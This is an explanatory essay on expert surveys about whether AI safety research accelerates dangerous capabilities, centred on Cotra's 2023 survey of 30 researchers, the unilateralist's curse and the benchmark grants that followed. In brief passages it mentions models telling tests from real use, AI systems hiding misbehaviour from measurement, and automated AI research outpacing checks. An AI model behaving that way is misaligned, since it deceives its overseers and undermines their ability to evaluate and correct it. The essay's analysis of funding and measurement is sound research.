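# Expert surveys on whether AI safety research speeds up dangerous AI capabilities

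## What experts are asked, and why funders ask them

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing severe harm. It includes tests of what a system can do, attempts to explain what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), and methods for training a model to behave as people want. Some of this work also makes AI systems more capable in general, a side effect that researchers call a capability externality. If the effect is large enough, it causes acceleration, meaning that more powerful or more dangerous systems exist sooner.

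Nobody can directly measure whether AI safety research speeds up dangerous capabilities, because that would require comparing our history with one in which the research never happened. Some funders and researchers have instead turned to expert elicitation, which means collecting informed people's judgements by a set procedure and treating the answers as evidence. Few surveys have included a direct question about acceleration. The issue comes up more often within another question, such as whether to take a certain job or publish a result.

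### How safety research could speed up AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI systems, and developers can work to raise their scores on it. Some of that work is now automatic. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) describes optimizers, programs that raise a system's benchmark score by searching for better prompts, workflows and settings, without retraining the model. A public body can use the same benchmark for an audit. The paper presents this double use as a benefit, and it probably is one for a company adapting a general model to a regional task. The worry is that developers could also use a benchmark of hazardous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, to improve those capabilities.

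The lack of a good benchmark may also hold back a capability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because the field has no strong benchmark for that ability. If so, a safety group that builds the first good test of a worrying ability also removes an obstacle to developing it.

The evidence on how much benchmarks guide developers' work is thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares estimates of models' capabilities from benchmarks that AI companies had optimized for with estimates from benchmarks they had not. The first set of estimates was higher by about two months' worth of progress, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about inflated scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether benchmarks accelerate capabilities, because if optimizing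 for a benchmark made a model better at everything, there would be no gap between the two sets.

Measurements can also attract money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays software experts to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and uses those times to estimate an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months over several years, and more recently every three to four. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the trend going. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, calls the performance of long-running AI agents the one exponential curve to bet on in its essay *2026: This is AGI*, and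 cites METR's measurements as proof. Neither piece shows that anyone would have spent less without METR's measurements.

In *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), an evaluations researcher who built one of METR's tasks argues that measuring AI capabilities speeds up their growth. The researcher compares this to Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company invested enough to keep up with the curve. A reader replied that METR published its chart only in March 2025, after companies had released the models on it, and that capabilities grow with computing power and data whatever anyone believes. The chart could not have influenced those early models, but it could have influenced later investment.

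Interpretability research can advance capabilities when someone explains how a network does something and someone else uses the explanation to design a better network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives two examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a classifier with record results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The later discovery of induction heads, small mechanisms in language models that continue a repeated pattern, led to better state space models, a rival to the design behind most language models. The essay uses these cases to rebut the charge that interpretability has led to no improvements, but a reader worried about acceleration would see them as evidence that it speeds up capabilities.

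Finally, a more reliable model sells better. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended working on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano's "wild" guess was that this work, together with early language-model training, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. In the commenter's view, ChatGPT differed from the older GPT-3 in little except RLHF and had done as much for capabilities research as some $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that training on good sample dialogues would have had a very similar effect, that the chat format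 and easy access mattered more, and that the public would have noticed the progress soon anyway. They disagreed mostly about what would have happened without the RLHF work, which can't be observed.

### What the same research could prevent

Measuring capabilities gives governments and companies something to act on. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments, and one common form of commitment requires a company to have a certain safeguard in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, argued in a call for proposals that such commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to be good enough. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein explained that METR worries most about AI systems taking over the labour of AI research, after which progress could outpace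 every method of checking them. Judging how close that is requires measuring how good the systems are at software and machine learning, and investors like to quote those same measurements.

Christiano offers a different defence, based on timing. Holding back useful methods, Christiano argues, creates an overhang, a stock of unused potential that developers later exploit quickly, so that progress is slower now and more abrupt afterwards. Christiano also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture disputes the overhang argument and the claim that others would soon do the same work anyway. Conjecture holds that the downsides are much greater than they look and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities.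 The two sides disagree partly about a factual question, how much of a delay today would last into later years, and partly about who carries the burden of proof.

Even within one research field, the balance can differ between projects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. This is a reason to favour tests of safety itself, since a good measure of safety would help with that problem and another measure of general ability would not.

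### Four questions that surveys run together

Taken literally, asking an expert whether a project "accelerates AI" means asking whether powerful systems will arrive any sooner because of it. Most successful research in the field probably has this effect to some degree, so a funder learns very little from a yes.

Both people in the exchange over RLHF agreed that the work brought AI capabilities sooner, but they were far apart on how much sooner. One measured the effect in days and the other in dollars of investment, and converting dollars into days requires a theory of what limits AI progress.

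Another question is whether the work contributes to differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that make it necessary, whatever happens to the overall pace. The idea predates the current AI debate and also applies to other technologies. *Differential technological development* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission energy as its model, because advancing it early reduces the harm from climate change without the need to stop economic growth.

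The last question is whether the project is good on balance. If experts are asked only this, and not how good or bad it is, the question is a net-sign question. It differs from a question about differential progress, as an invented example shows. A testing tool brings a hazardous capability forward by one month and the safeguard against it by three. If the safeguard was going to arrive one month after the capability, it now arrives one month before, and the tool may have prevented a disaster. If the safeguard was going to arrive twenty-six months after the capability, it is still two years late, and everyone has one month less to prepare. In both cases the tool accelerates AI by one month and the safeguard gains two months on the capability, but the answer to the net-sign question changes.

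A gain in safety can also do harm by itself. One respondent in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of experts' views on jobs that advance capabilities, says such a gain may hide evidence of later problems or lead a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have judged too risky.

### The unilateralist's curse

A funder could answer all four questions alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the usual argument against doing so. When any one of several parties can act without the others, the most optimistic party decides, so the group does harmful things too often, even if every party means well and has unbiased judgement. One of the paper's examples is the European rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced it, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who in 1859 thought a few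 rabbits could do little harm.

The model behind the argument is short. A project has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N parties forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, each party has some probability p of overestimating it enough to act. The chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the probability that all ten reject it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The applicant therefore has a 65% chance of finding at least one funder. If the project instead needs approval from at least six of the ten, the chance that it goes ahead is the sum, for k from 6 to 10, of C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k funders out of ten. That is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800.

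Caution can stop good projects, so the same calculation is worth doing for a good project that each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting.

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | almost always |
| At least six of ten | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| All ten | one in ten billion | 35% |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues count it as part of the same problem, because one party with a veto can block a good initiative as easily as a lone enthusiast can start a bad one.

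These figures depend heavily on the funders judging independently. Funders who talk to the same people and read the same essays will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten share a single error, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead is 10% under every rule in the table, so voting doesn't help. The figures also assume that each funder is right more often than wrong. If each had a 60% chance of wrongly approving the harmful project, requiring a majority of six would let it through 63% of the time. Finally, the figures assume that the project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, which is doubtful when one funder would attach safety conditions and another would not.

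The paper's general advice, the principle of conformity, is to become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. It describes several ways to do this. The parties can share their data and reasoning, although this takes time, often leaves them disagreeing, and defeats its purpose when the information itself is dangerous. They can also correct for the curse privately, by asking what the project would be worth given that their own estimate is the highest. In the paper's example, where true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, a party should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when it knows of one other party, or above 1 when it knows of three others. This method requires no communication, but few real decisions can be quantified so precisely.

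The remaining option, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought", is to keep one's opinion but give up the decision. A party can defer to existing laws and institutions, to a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, to its best guess at the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until the field could discuss the risks at the Asilomar conference the next year. A survey of experts combines elements of sharing and voting, which is why Open Philanthropy ran one in 2023 before offering grants for measuring what language models can do.

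Not everyone accepts the diagnosis of a unilateralist's curse. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that in the past the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone much more broadly. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse does not affect every agent, because rational ones can allow for it. For a funder, the effect of a vote depends largely on how cautious the field already is. If its members already avoid anything that touches capabilities, a vote among them adds caution where there may be too much.

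### The parts of an elicitation

The people who answer an expert survey are its panel. Bostrom and colleagues would start with the people able to carry out a project, but they note that this excludes some who lack the means only because they thought the project a bad idea and never acquired them. A panel of people who build benchmarks for a living has the same bias, since it leaves out those who chose not to do that work because they thought it a bad idea.

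The briefing, which the panel reads beforehand, gives its members a shared set of facts. But if the person who wants the project writes it, any slant reaches every member, and their errors are no longer independent.

The question is the exact wording put to the panel, and it determines which of the four matters above the answers address. The answer scale is the set of replies allowed, such as yes or no, five steps from negative to positive, or a number of days. It also determines whether a respondent may say "no idea".

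Aggregation turns the answers into one verdict by a vote, a median or an average, and the choice of method can reverse the result. If nine members expect a benefit of 1 and the tenth expects a harm of 20, the project wins the vote nine to one, but the average answer is a harm of 1.1.

The decision rule specifies what the funder will do with the verdict, such as cancelling the project if most of the panel opposes it. The rule is most useful when the funder sets it before seeing any answers. Without a rule, the funder can go ahead regardless of the replies, and is then acting as unilaterally as before.

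## A funder's survey on measuring language models, 2023

In the summer of 2023, Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to pay researchers to measure what large language models can do in the real world. Cotra planned to issue a request for proposals (RFP), a funder's public call for projects of a stated kind. Cotra expected the research to bring powerful AI closer but still thought it worth funding. Before launching the call, Cotra asked 47 other people about the plan to check that going ahead would not be an instance of the unilateralist's curse. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (Cotra, 2023) includes the email, the questions, the totals and some of the individual answers.

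### The panel and the briefing

Everyone on the list was relatively senior and had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a catastrophe on that scale). Cotra looked for people who had probably already thought about the dangers of sharing information on AI capabilities. The list covered the main sectors and schools of thought in the field, including academics, policy specialists, AI company staff, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about AI. Cotra gave some weight to the size of each sector and to whether a person was likely to have formed an independent opinion. Respondents could use the form to suggest people or schools of thought that Cotra had missed, but nobody did.

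A panel of people who worry about AI is a reasonable choice for this purpose, because the unilateralist's curse arises among people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. But because of that choice, the results can't be extended to AI researchers in general.

Thirty people replied, and 17 of them let Cotra publish their names. They included Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper that named the curse; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Nate Soares of MIRI; and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who were also named, worked at Open Philanthropy. Cotra is married to Christiano, and disclosed that this made the Alignment Research Center's testing team, ARC Evals, ineligible for the money. ARC Evals later became METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons.

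In the email, Cotra asked for answers by 8 September and proposed funding better measurements of systems built from language models, similar to the work of ARC Evals. Cotra acknowledged that the work would probably "shorten timelines to superhuman AI", but thought the benefits outweighed this drawback. Good measurements would convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and would make it possible to require particular precautions once models reached particular capabilities.

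The email linked to a one-page discussion of the risks and benefits and a roughly four-page description of the projects Cotra hoped to fund. Respondents could skip the longer document, especially if they already knew ARC Evals' work. It focused mainly on tests of agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal through a series of actions, such as browsing websites or running code. Existing tests mostly used simple errands like cancelling an order, though agents still failed about 90% of the tasks in one of them, WebArena. Cotra wanted much harder tasks, up to finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in real software, because models' scores on tests had been rising faster than forecasters expected. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top score rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 50% in mid-2022, a level that a group of skilled forecasters had not expected until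 2025.

The same document proposed randomised trials of how much language models help people at work. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, had run one in 2022. Programmers with its AI assistant finished a task in about an hour instead of two. Cotra was particularly interested in trials on programming and machine-learning research, since AI that speeds up those jobs could speed up its own development. The document also proposed polls of users, collections of real examples, forecasts and workshops.

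Like benchmarks, trials of AI assistants could accelerate AI. A trial in which programmers work twice as fast with an assistant is good publicity for the company that sells it.

### The three closed questions

The form had five questions of substance. Two were boxes for written explanations, and the other three had fixed answers.

In the first closed question, which was optional, Cotra asked for each person's instinct about running the RFP, "before deep thought or deference to other people". The choices were "Yay, I like it!", "Ugh, can you not?", not having much of an instinct, and being torn or finding it complicated.

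In the second, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how independent their view was on the benefits and harms of producing and sharing information about AI capabilities. A 1 meant they deferred almost entirely to others, and a 5 meant they had a very well-developed view of their own.

In the third and most important question, Cotra asked whether, all things considered, running the RFP would be positive or negative, "ignoring opportunity cost". Respondents were thus to compare the RFP with doing nothing, not with other uses of the same money and effort. They could answer positive, lean positive, no idea, lean negative or negative. "No idea" was for people who put the probability that the RFP was good at about 50%, or whose estimate swung wildly around that figure.

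The choice between "positive" and "lean positive" depended on confidence. Cotra asked people to compare their confidence with what they usually have on debated questions of AI strategy, because some people are surer of everything than others. For example, someone who puts the chance that the RFP is harmful at 55%, and never goes much above 55% on any question of this kind, should choose "negative", the strongest answer available.

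This adjustment makes the answers fairer to cautious people but harder to interpret. One person who chose "positive" may have been 55% sure and another 95% sure, and the totals don't distinguish them. In the previous section's terms, Cotra asked a net-sign question and added a confidence rating. Respondents didn't have to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive, or whether safety would gain on capabilities. The acceleration in the survey's title was a premise of the email, and respondents weighed it privately.

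### The results

The response rate was 64%, and all 30 people who replied answered all three closed questions. Sixteen had a positive instinct about the idea, 11 were torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no instinct about it. Twenty-five rated their independence at 4 or 5. The answers to the main question were as follows:

| Overall view | Confidence, compared with the person's other views on AI strategy | People |
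|---|---|---|
| Positive | As high as it ever gets | 11 |
| Lean positive | Lower | 14 |
| No idea | About 50% either way | 4 |
| Lean negative | Lower | 1 |
| Negative | As high as it ever gets | 0 |

Only 16 people instinctively liked the RFP, but 25 ended up supporting it, so at least nine were persuaded by reflection or by other people's opinions. Respondents expressed most of their doubt in the confidence rating, and more of them leaned towards the RFP than firmly backed it.

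Eight respondents let Cotra publish their answers to the closed questions.

| Respondent | Instinct | Independence | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | Torn | 4 | Lean positive |
| Buck Shlegeris | Likes it | 3 | Lean positive |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Likes it | 5 | Positive |
| Evan Hubinger | Likes it | 4 | Lean positive |
| Jonathan Uesato | Likes it | 5 | Positive |
| Michael Aird | Torn | 3 | Lean positive |
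| Nate Soares | Torn | 5 | No idea |
| Oliver Habryka | Torn | 5 | Lean positive |

The person who leaned negative is not among them, so the reasons of the plan's only outright opponent have never become public.

### Reasons the respondents gave

Four of the eight also released their written comments, and those from the two who had answered "positive" show that the answer could include doubt. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, was not confident that the RFP would do good, but was as confident as on any other question of AI strategy. Kokotajlo also saw a roughly 50% chance that Cotra had a better use of the time. The totals did not reflect that doubt because respondents were told to ignore opportunity cost.

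Uesato was "quite confident" about the plan but would have been more confident in a narrower one focused on tests for dangerous capabilities. Uesato thought such tests were more closely connected to safety, had results that were easier to interpret, and did less to advance capabilities in general. Cotra's draft included these tests but also covered many other topics, such as how useful language models are in ordinary jobs.

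Soares had no idea whether the RFP was good, but mainly doubted that it would help. Evaluations might miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. Even accurate evaluations might be of little use, because Soares saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities once they were found. Developers might train their models until the warning signs disappeared, or carry on regardless. Or they might realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another route to advanced technology. If slowing down was the only good outcome, Soares preferred to start immediately by putting hard limits on capabilities and developing alternatives to the current kind of AI. Evaluations could help set and enforce those limits, but Soares did not expect people to use them that way.

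This objection is separate from the worry about acceleration, and it can decide whether a measurement is worth making even when the acceleration is small. If the measurement has almost no benefit, even a day's acceleration outweighs it.

Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the only one of the four to say at what scale a project would become harmful. To Habryka, a grant to pay for a $5 million run training leading language models on a wide variety of games seemed bad. Smaller runs that adjusted an existing model for under about $1 million were probably good on balance, and Habryka left the range in between open. Habryka was fairly sure that slowing AI down is good, and less sure about general interpretability research than about Cotra's plan.

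Habryka worried about what the money would buy. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a set of slides presenting the finished calls, gives a grant range of $0.3 million to $3 million, so the largest grants could in principle have paid for a training run above Habryka's lower figure. But the slides also rule out projects to build more capable agents or tools. If the funder kept to that rule, it excluded the kind of project Habryka feared.

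### Christiano's argument for sharing capability information

Christiano (2023) had made a much fuller case for measurement that same summer in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The ARC Evals team had asked him to explain publicly why it should share more of what it learned from testing models. He defended releasing test tasks, results and descriptions of what models do well and badly, as well as small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results.

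Christiano mainly argues that people who underestimate AI systems handle them badly. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. It may trust a safety test because it wrongly believes the model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond mostly to dangerous capabilities that somebody has demonstrated. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

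Christiano accepted that the same information can speed up AI, by attracting investment and by showing researchers where models fail, but expected the effects to be modest:

- Developers were already expanding so fast that they were running short of chips and trained staff, so further enthusiasm would buy them less and less. Policy had no such limit.
- People who work with language models know them well already. Published results mostly inform everyone else.
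- Recent progress had come from larger models and more efficient training, which didn't depend much on a detailed picture of what models could do.
- Useful tricks tend to appear anyway. Several people independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, within two months of the release of GPT-3.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration. The second point is weaker than it looks, because "everyone else" includes investors such as Sequoia as well as governments.

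Christiano had a separate argument about agents in particular, which were then primitive. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. That left an overhang, and using it up early would slow progress later. Christiano estimated that each day of acceleration from better agents in 2023 would return about half a day afterwards, and that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety work as a day in 2023. With r for the days returned and v for the relative value of a later day, the net gain from one day of acceleration is

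rv − 1

Christiano's guesses, r = 0.5 and v = 2, give a net gain of zero. But Christiano was sympathetic to any value of r from 0 to 0.9, and if v stays at 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Christiano thought v might be well above 2 for policy work, which would make the trade favourable. Nobody has measured either number. Christiano also pointed out that the argument does not apply to AI progress as a whole, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. The average of r over all kinds of progress is therefore zero.

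Christiano also thought agents were a relatively safe form of AI. Agents of that period worked in steps that people could read, and used models that chose actions a human would approve of. Better agents would therefore let society reach a given level of capability with smaller, less opaque models. Even so, Christiano did not recommend deliberately speeding up their development.

Habryka disputed this in the comments but agreed that sharing capability information was still good overall. He expected developers to get better agents by training them directly on long, complicated tasks, rewarding success with little regard for whether people could understand the steps. Such agents would be among the hardest to check. Christiano replied that this kind of training would make at most a marginal difference, and predicted that models would gain more and more from chain of thought and tool use. OpenAI's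 o1 model, released in September 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and other companies soon took the same approach. The training mattered far more than Christiano expected, though it largely improved chain of thought, where he had predicted gains.

Another commenter accepted the argument about measurement but doubted the one about agents. Christiano answered that either argument was enough to justify sharing, and conceded that the essay was not very well constructed. The same commenter also worried that AI companies would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. Someone replied that the team's first report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. This is no longer the case, because METR now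 publishes a time horizon for each model.

Christiano agreed that small groups should not act alone against a consensus about risk, but believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing. Christiano thought that most members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, might support it too, despite expecting them to be among the most sceptical groups. Christiano would have been more doubtful if there were evidence that most people in a relevant community opposed sharing. Cotra's survey partly tested this, although Christiano was one of its 30 respondents.

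### Criticisms of the survey

Cotra's post drew one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter took no position on the RFP but thought an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and seemed to have picked the 47 people personally. The email began "I want to launch". The survey was also not anonymous, as stated on the form, so Cotra could see who had given which answer.

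All of this would tend to push answers towards yes. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of work on AI risk, and had made grants to MIRI and to Redwood Research, which Shlegeris helped found. Anyone who hoped for another grant had a reason not to call a program officer's project harmful. Zabel and Muehlhauser had a different reason for tact, since they were judging a colleague's plan. Cotra still knew the identities of the 13 people who kept their names out of the published post.

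There was also a risk of anchoring, in which people's answers drift towards the first opinion they hear. In a forum discussion of another survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant suggested that its estimates of the danger were unusually high because respondents knew its author thought the risk was high and gave answers to match. Cotra's email told respondents her view and her reasons for it. Their high ratings for independence don't rule out an effect, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Habryka gave a 5 and noted that many of the underlying ideas had come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and others close to MIRI.

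Some things count in the survey's favour. Cotra granted the main objection, that the work would accelerate AI, before anyone raised it. Soares told a major funder, under their own name, that the project might do harm if carried out badly. Cotra also warned in the email that the result would depend on who was surveyed, and hoped it would be lopsided enough to hold for any sensible choice of panel. Cotra argued that if 80% voted one way, a critic would have to give the dissenters much more weight to reverse the result. In the end, 83% were on the positive side.

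The finding that most of this panel did not oppose the RFP is fairly secure. If all 17 people who never replied had opposed it, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a majority, with 18 opposed. If all 14 people who leaned positive had secretly leaned negative, 15 of the 30 who replied would have been opposed, exactly half. Politeness and anchoring are unlikely to have had that much effect. The strength of the support is much less certain, because a small bias is enough to turn "no idea" into "lean positive".

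The choice of people is harder to defend with arithmetic. Someone else's list might have included more people like Soares, or more who thought the field should not measure capabilities at all. Cotra tried to guard against this by including the main schools of thought, but did not publish how many of the 47 came from each.

Better safeguards would have taken little effort. Another organisation could have collected the answers and removed the names before passing them on. Cotra could also have sent half the panel a neutral description of the project and the other half the original email. Comparing the two groups' answers would have shown how much the author's opinion influenced them, though with 15 people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

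Cotra did not reply to the criticism. On LessWrong, the post received a single comment, from a reader who asked what Cotra thought of Soares's and Habryka's points. That comment also went unanswered.

### What "97% would not vote to stop" means

Cotra wrote in summary that 29 of the 30 respondents (97%) would not vote to stop the RFP. The figure combines the 25 people on the positive side with the four who had no idea. It is an inference, because the form had no question about stopping the RFP. Someone who sees an even chance of harm might well vote to stop a project as a precaution. Soares, one of the 29, would have preferred the effort to go elsewhere.

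The inference is fair for Cotra's purpose. Cotra had said in advance, in the email, that the survey was meant to find out whether a majority of informed and thoughtful people would want to stop the project. People with no opinion don't belong to such a majority. The median answer, which Cotra had also mentioned in the email, was "lean positive". A stricter rule that required active support for a project would use the 83% instead. A later section compares the effects of different rules.

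A respondent could answer "positive" and still agree with Cotra, who expected the work to speed AI up, so the 97% doesn't measure how many people thought it would leave the pace of AI unchanged. It also isn't the probability that the RFP was a good idea, because Cotra did not choose the panel at random, and 30 people who read the same essays can make the same mistake.

Even the individual answers don't show whether the expected benefit exceeded the expected harm, because Cotra defined the scale in terms of confidence. A respondent who saw a 70% chance of a benefit of 1 and a 30% chance of a harm of 5 would be fairly confident that the RFP would turn out well and could reasonably choose "lean positive". Yet the average outcome would be a harm of 0.8. Respondents may have allowed for this, since Cotra asked for a view with all things considered, but the wording didn't require it. The difference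 between confidence and expected value matters most for people who think that acceleration probably does little damage but could contribute to a catastrophe.

The panel also judged a draft of the project description, which Cotra had written in late July and early August. After the survey, Cotra split the single request for proposals into two. Cotra (2023) announced them in *Two New Requests for Proposals* on 10 November, the same day as the survey results. One offered money for benchmarks of agents, and the other for studying and forecasting the real-world effects of language models. Coefficient Giving explains in the benchmark call, which remains on its website, that almost no existing benchmarks were designed to track the extreme capabilities that many experts thought agents might have within years. The respondents had approved of measuring such capabilities in general, without seeing any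 applications, so the funder still had to choose which benchmarks to pay for.

After the calls opened, the survey was used to answer people who worried about acceleration. One of the slides for *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* is headed "What about the capabilities externalities?" The presenter answers that for most benchmarks, agreement about what AI can do and better governance are worth the acceleration, and that withholding a benchmark can sometimes reduce the risk. The slide then refers readers to Cotra's survey of 30 "AI safety researchers". That description is too narrow, because the panel included philosophers and grantmakers. The panel did not consider individual benchmarks, so its answers can't show that the benefits are worth the acceleration for most of them.

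The answers also date from September 2023, when there was little experience of how companies and governments would react to such measurements. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" stands for expected value), Guthmann (2026) put much the same question to the Effective Altruism Forum, and both people who replied were sceptical. Nick Laing thought that benchmarking was probably harmful on balance, since it gives companies targets to compete over and better ways to measure their progress. Michael Dickens called faster AI development the biggest drawback "by far" and doubted that the benefits had appeared. His examples were Anthropic and OpenAI, which had found that their latest models might cross the companies' own thresholds for serious danger, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and had released them anyway. Two forum replies are much weaker evidence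 than Cotra's panel, and a company may release such a model with added safeguards, as many of the commitments require. But Dickens's examples are relevant to Soares's doubt in 2023 about whether anyone would act on a warning.

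## What the funded benchmarks led to

Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million in grants by the time it closed its call for agent benchmarks in July 2024. Some of that money can be traced to a public benchmark. Tracing its effect on the pace of AI development is much harder, even though METR has now measured that pace from inside a leading AI company.

### What the call asked for

Applicants had to create a set of tasks in which an agent pursues an objective by acting on something outside itself, such as a virtual computer, the internet or a person. They also had to test at least one agent on the tasks and report the results. Open Philanthropy hoped the benchmarks would narrow a disagreement between experts who expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years and those who thought narrow tests and anecdotes had exaggerated what language models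 could do. A high score on a good benchmark should make a sceptic more open to the first view, and a low score should partly reassure someone who feared an imminent catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy looked for three qualities in a benchmark. The first was construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, so the funder preferred tasks from real professions to games. The second was that the hardest tasks be consequential. Its extreme example was AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars, but it would accept tasks that take a human expert a few hours. The third was that scores rise gradually as agents improve. Scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped too quickly to serve as a warning, so Open Philanthropy suggested giving partial credit and including easier versions of the hard tasks.

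These qualities also make a benchmark useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Tasks from real jobs teach skills that customers will pay for, and partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from before it can finish a task. A funder can't easily support a sensitive test of agents without also funding good training material for them. Keeping the tasks private reduces the problem but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

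Open Philanthropy excluded tests of models' values and of whether agents refuse harmful requests, because it wanted to know how competent agents are when they don't refuse. That suited the aim of forecasting, but it also ruled out some of the tests that would be least useful for building a stronger agent.

### Four grants and their results

The four grants below came from the call. They add up to about $4.3 million, roughly a sixth of the announced total, so they may not be typical.

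| Recipient | Grant | What the benchmark should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | $1,045,620 | Software engineering |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 over two years | Evaluating, replicating and conducting scientific research |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research and development |

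Open Philanthropy's record of the Carnegie Mellon grant lists the project's leader, Graham Neubig, and the kinds of work to test. Its record for the Center for Open Science gives only the purpose and the sum. *Algorithmic Research Group*, a record published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, dates the last award to August 2024 and mentions earlier support in September 2023. None of these records lists a finished benchmark.

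The Carnegie Mellon grant is the easiest to match with a result. In December 2024, Neubig and colleagues released TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents browse internal websites, write code and message simulated co-workers. The paper's subtitle repeats the title of Open Philanthropy's call almost word for word, and the benchmark gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints, as the funder had suggested. The best agent at the time completed 24% of the 175 tasks.

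Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, had already helped create SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems reported by users of open-source software. SWE-bench became one of the best-known tests of AI programmers. OpenAI released a checked subset of it in August 2024, and the leading developers then routinely reported their scores on that subset when they launched new models. Researchers also began to build training material in the same style, including SWE-Gym, a collection of over 2,400 programming tasks for training agents. Neubig is one of its creators.

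So developers report scores on this kind of benchmark, and researchers train agents on similar tasks. But SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the month before the call opened, so Open Philanthropy's money can't have caused its early success. The grant paid for further work by a group whose test was already becoming a standard. To blame the grant for speeding up the development of AI programmers, a critic would have to show that the later work gave developers something SWE-bench had not.

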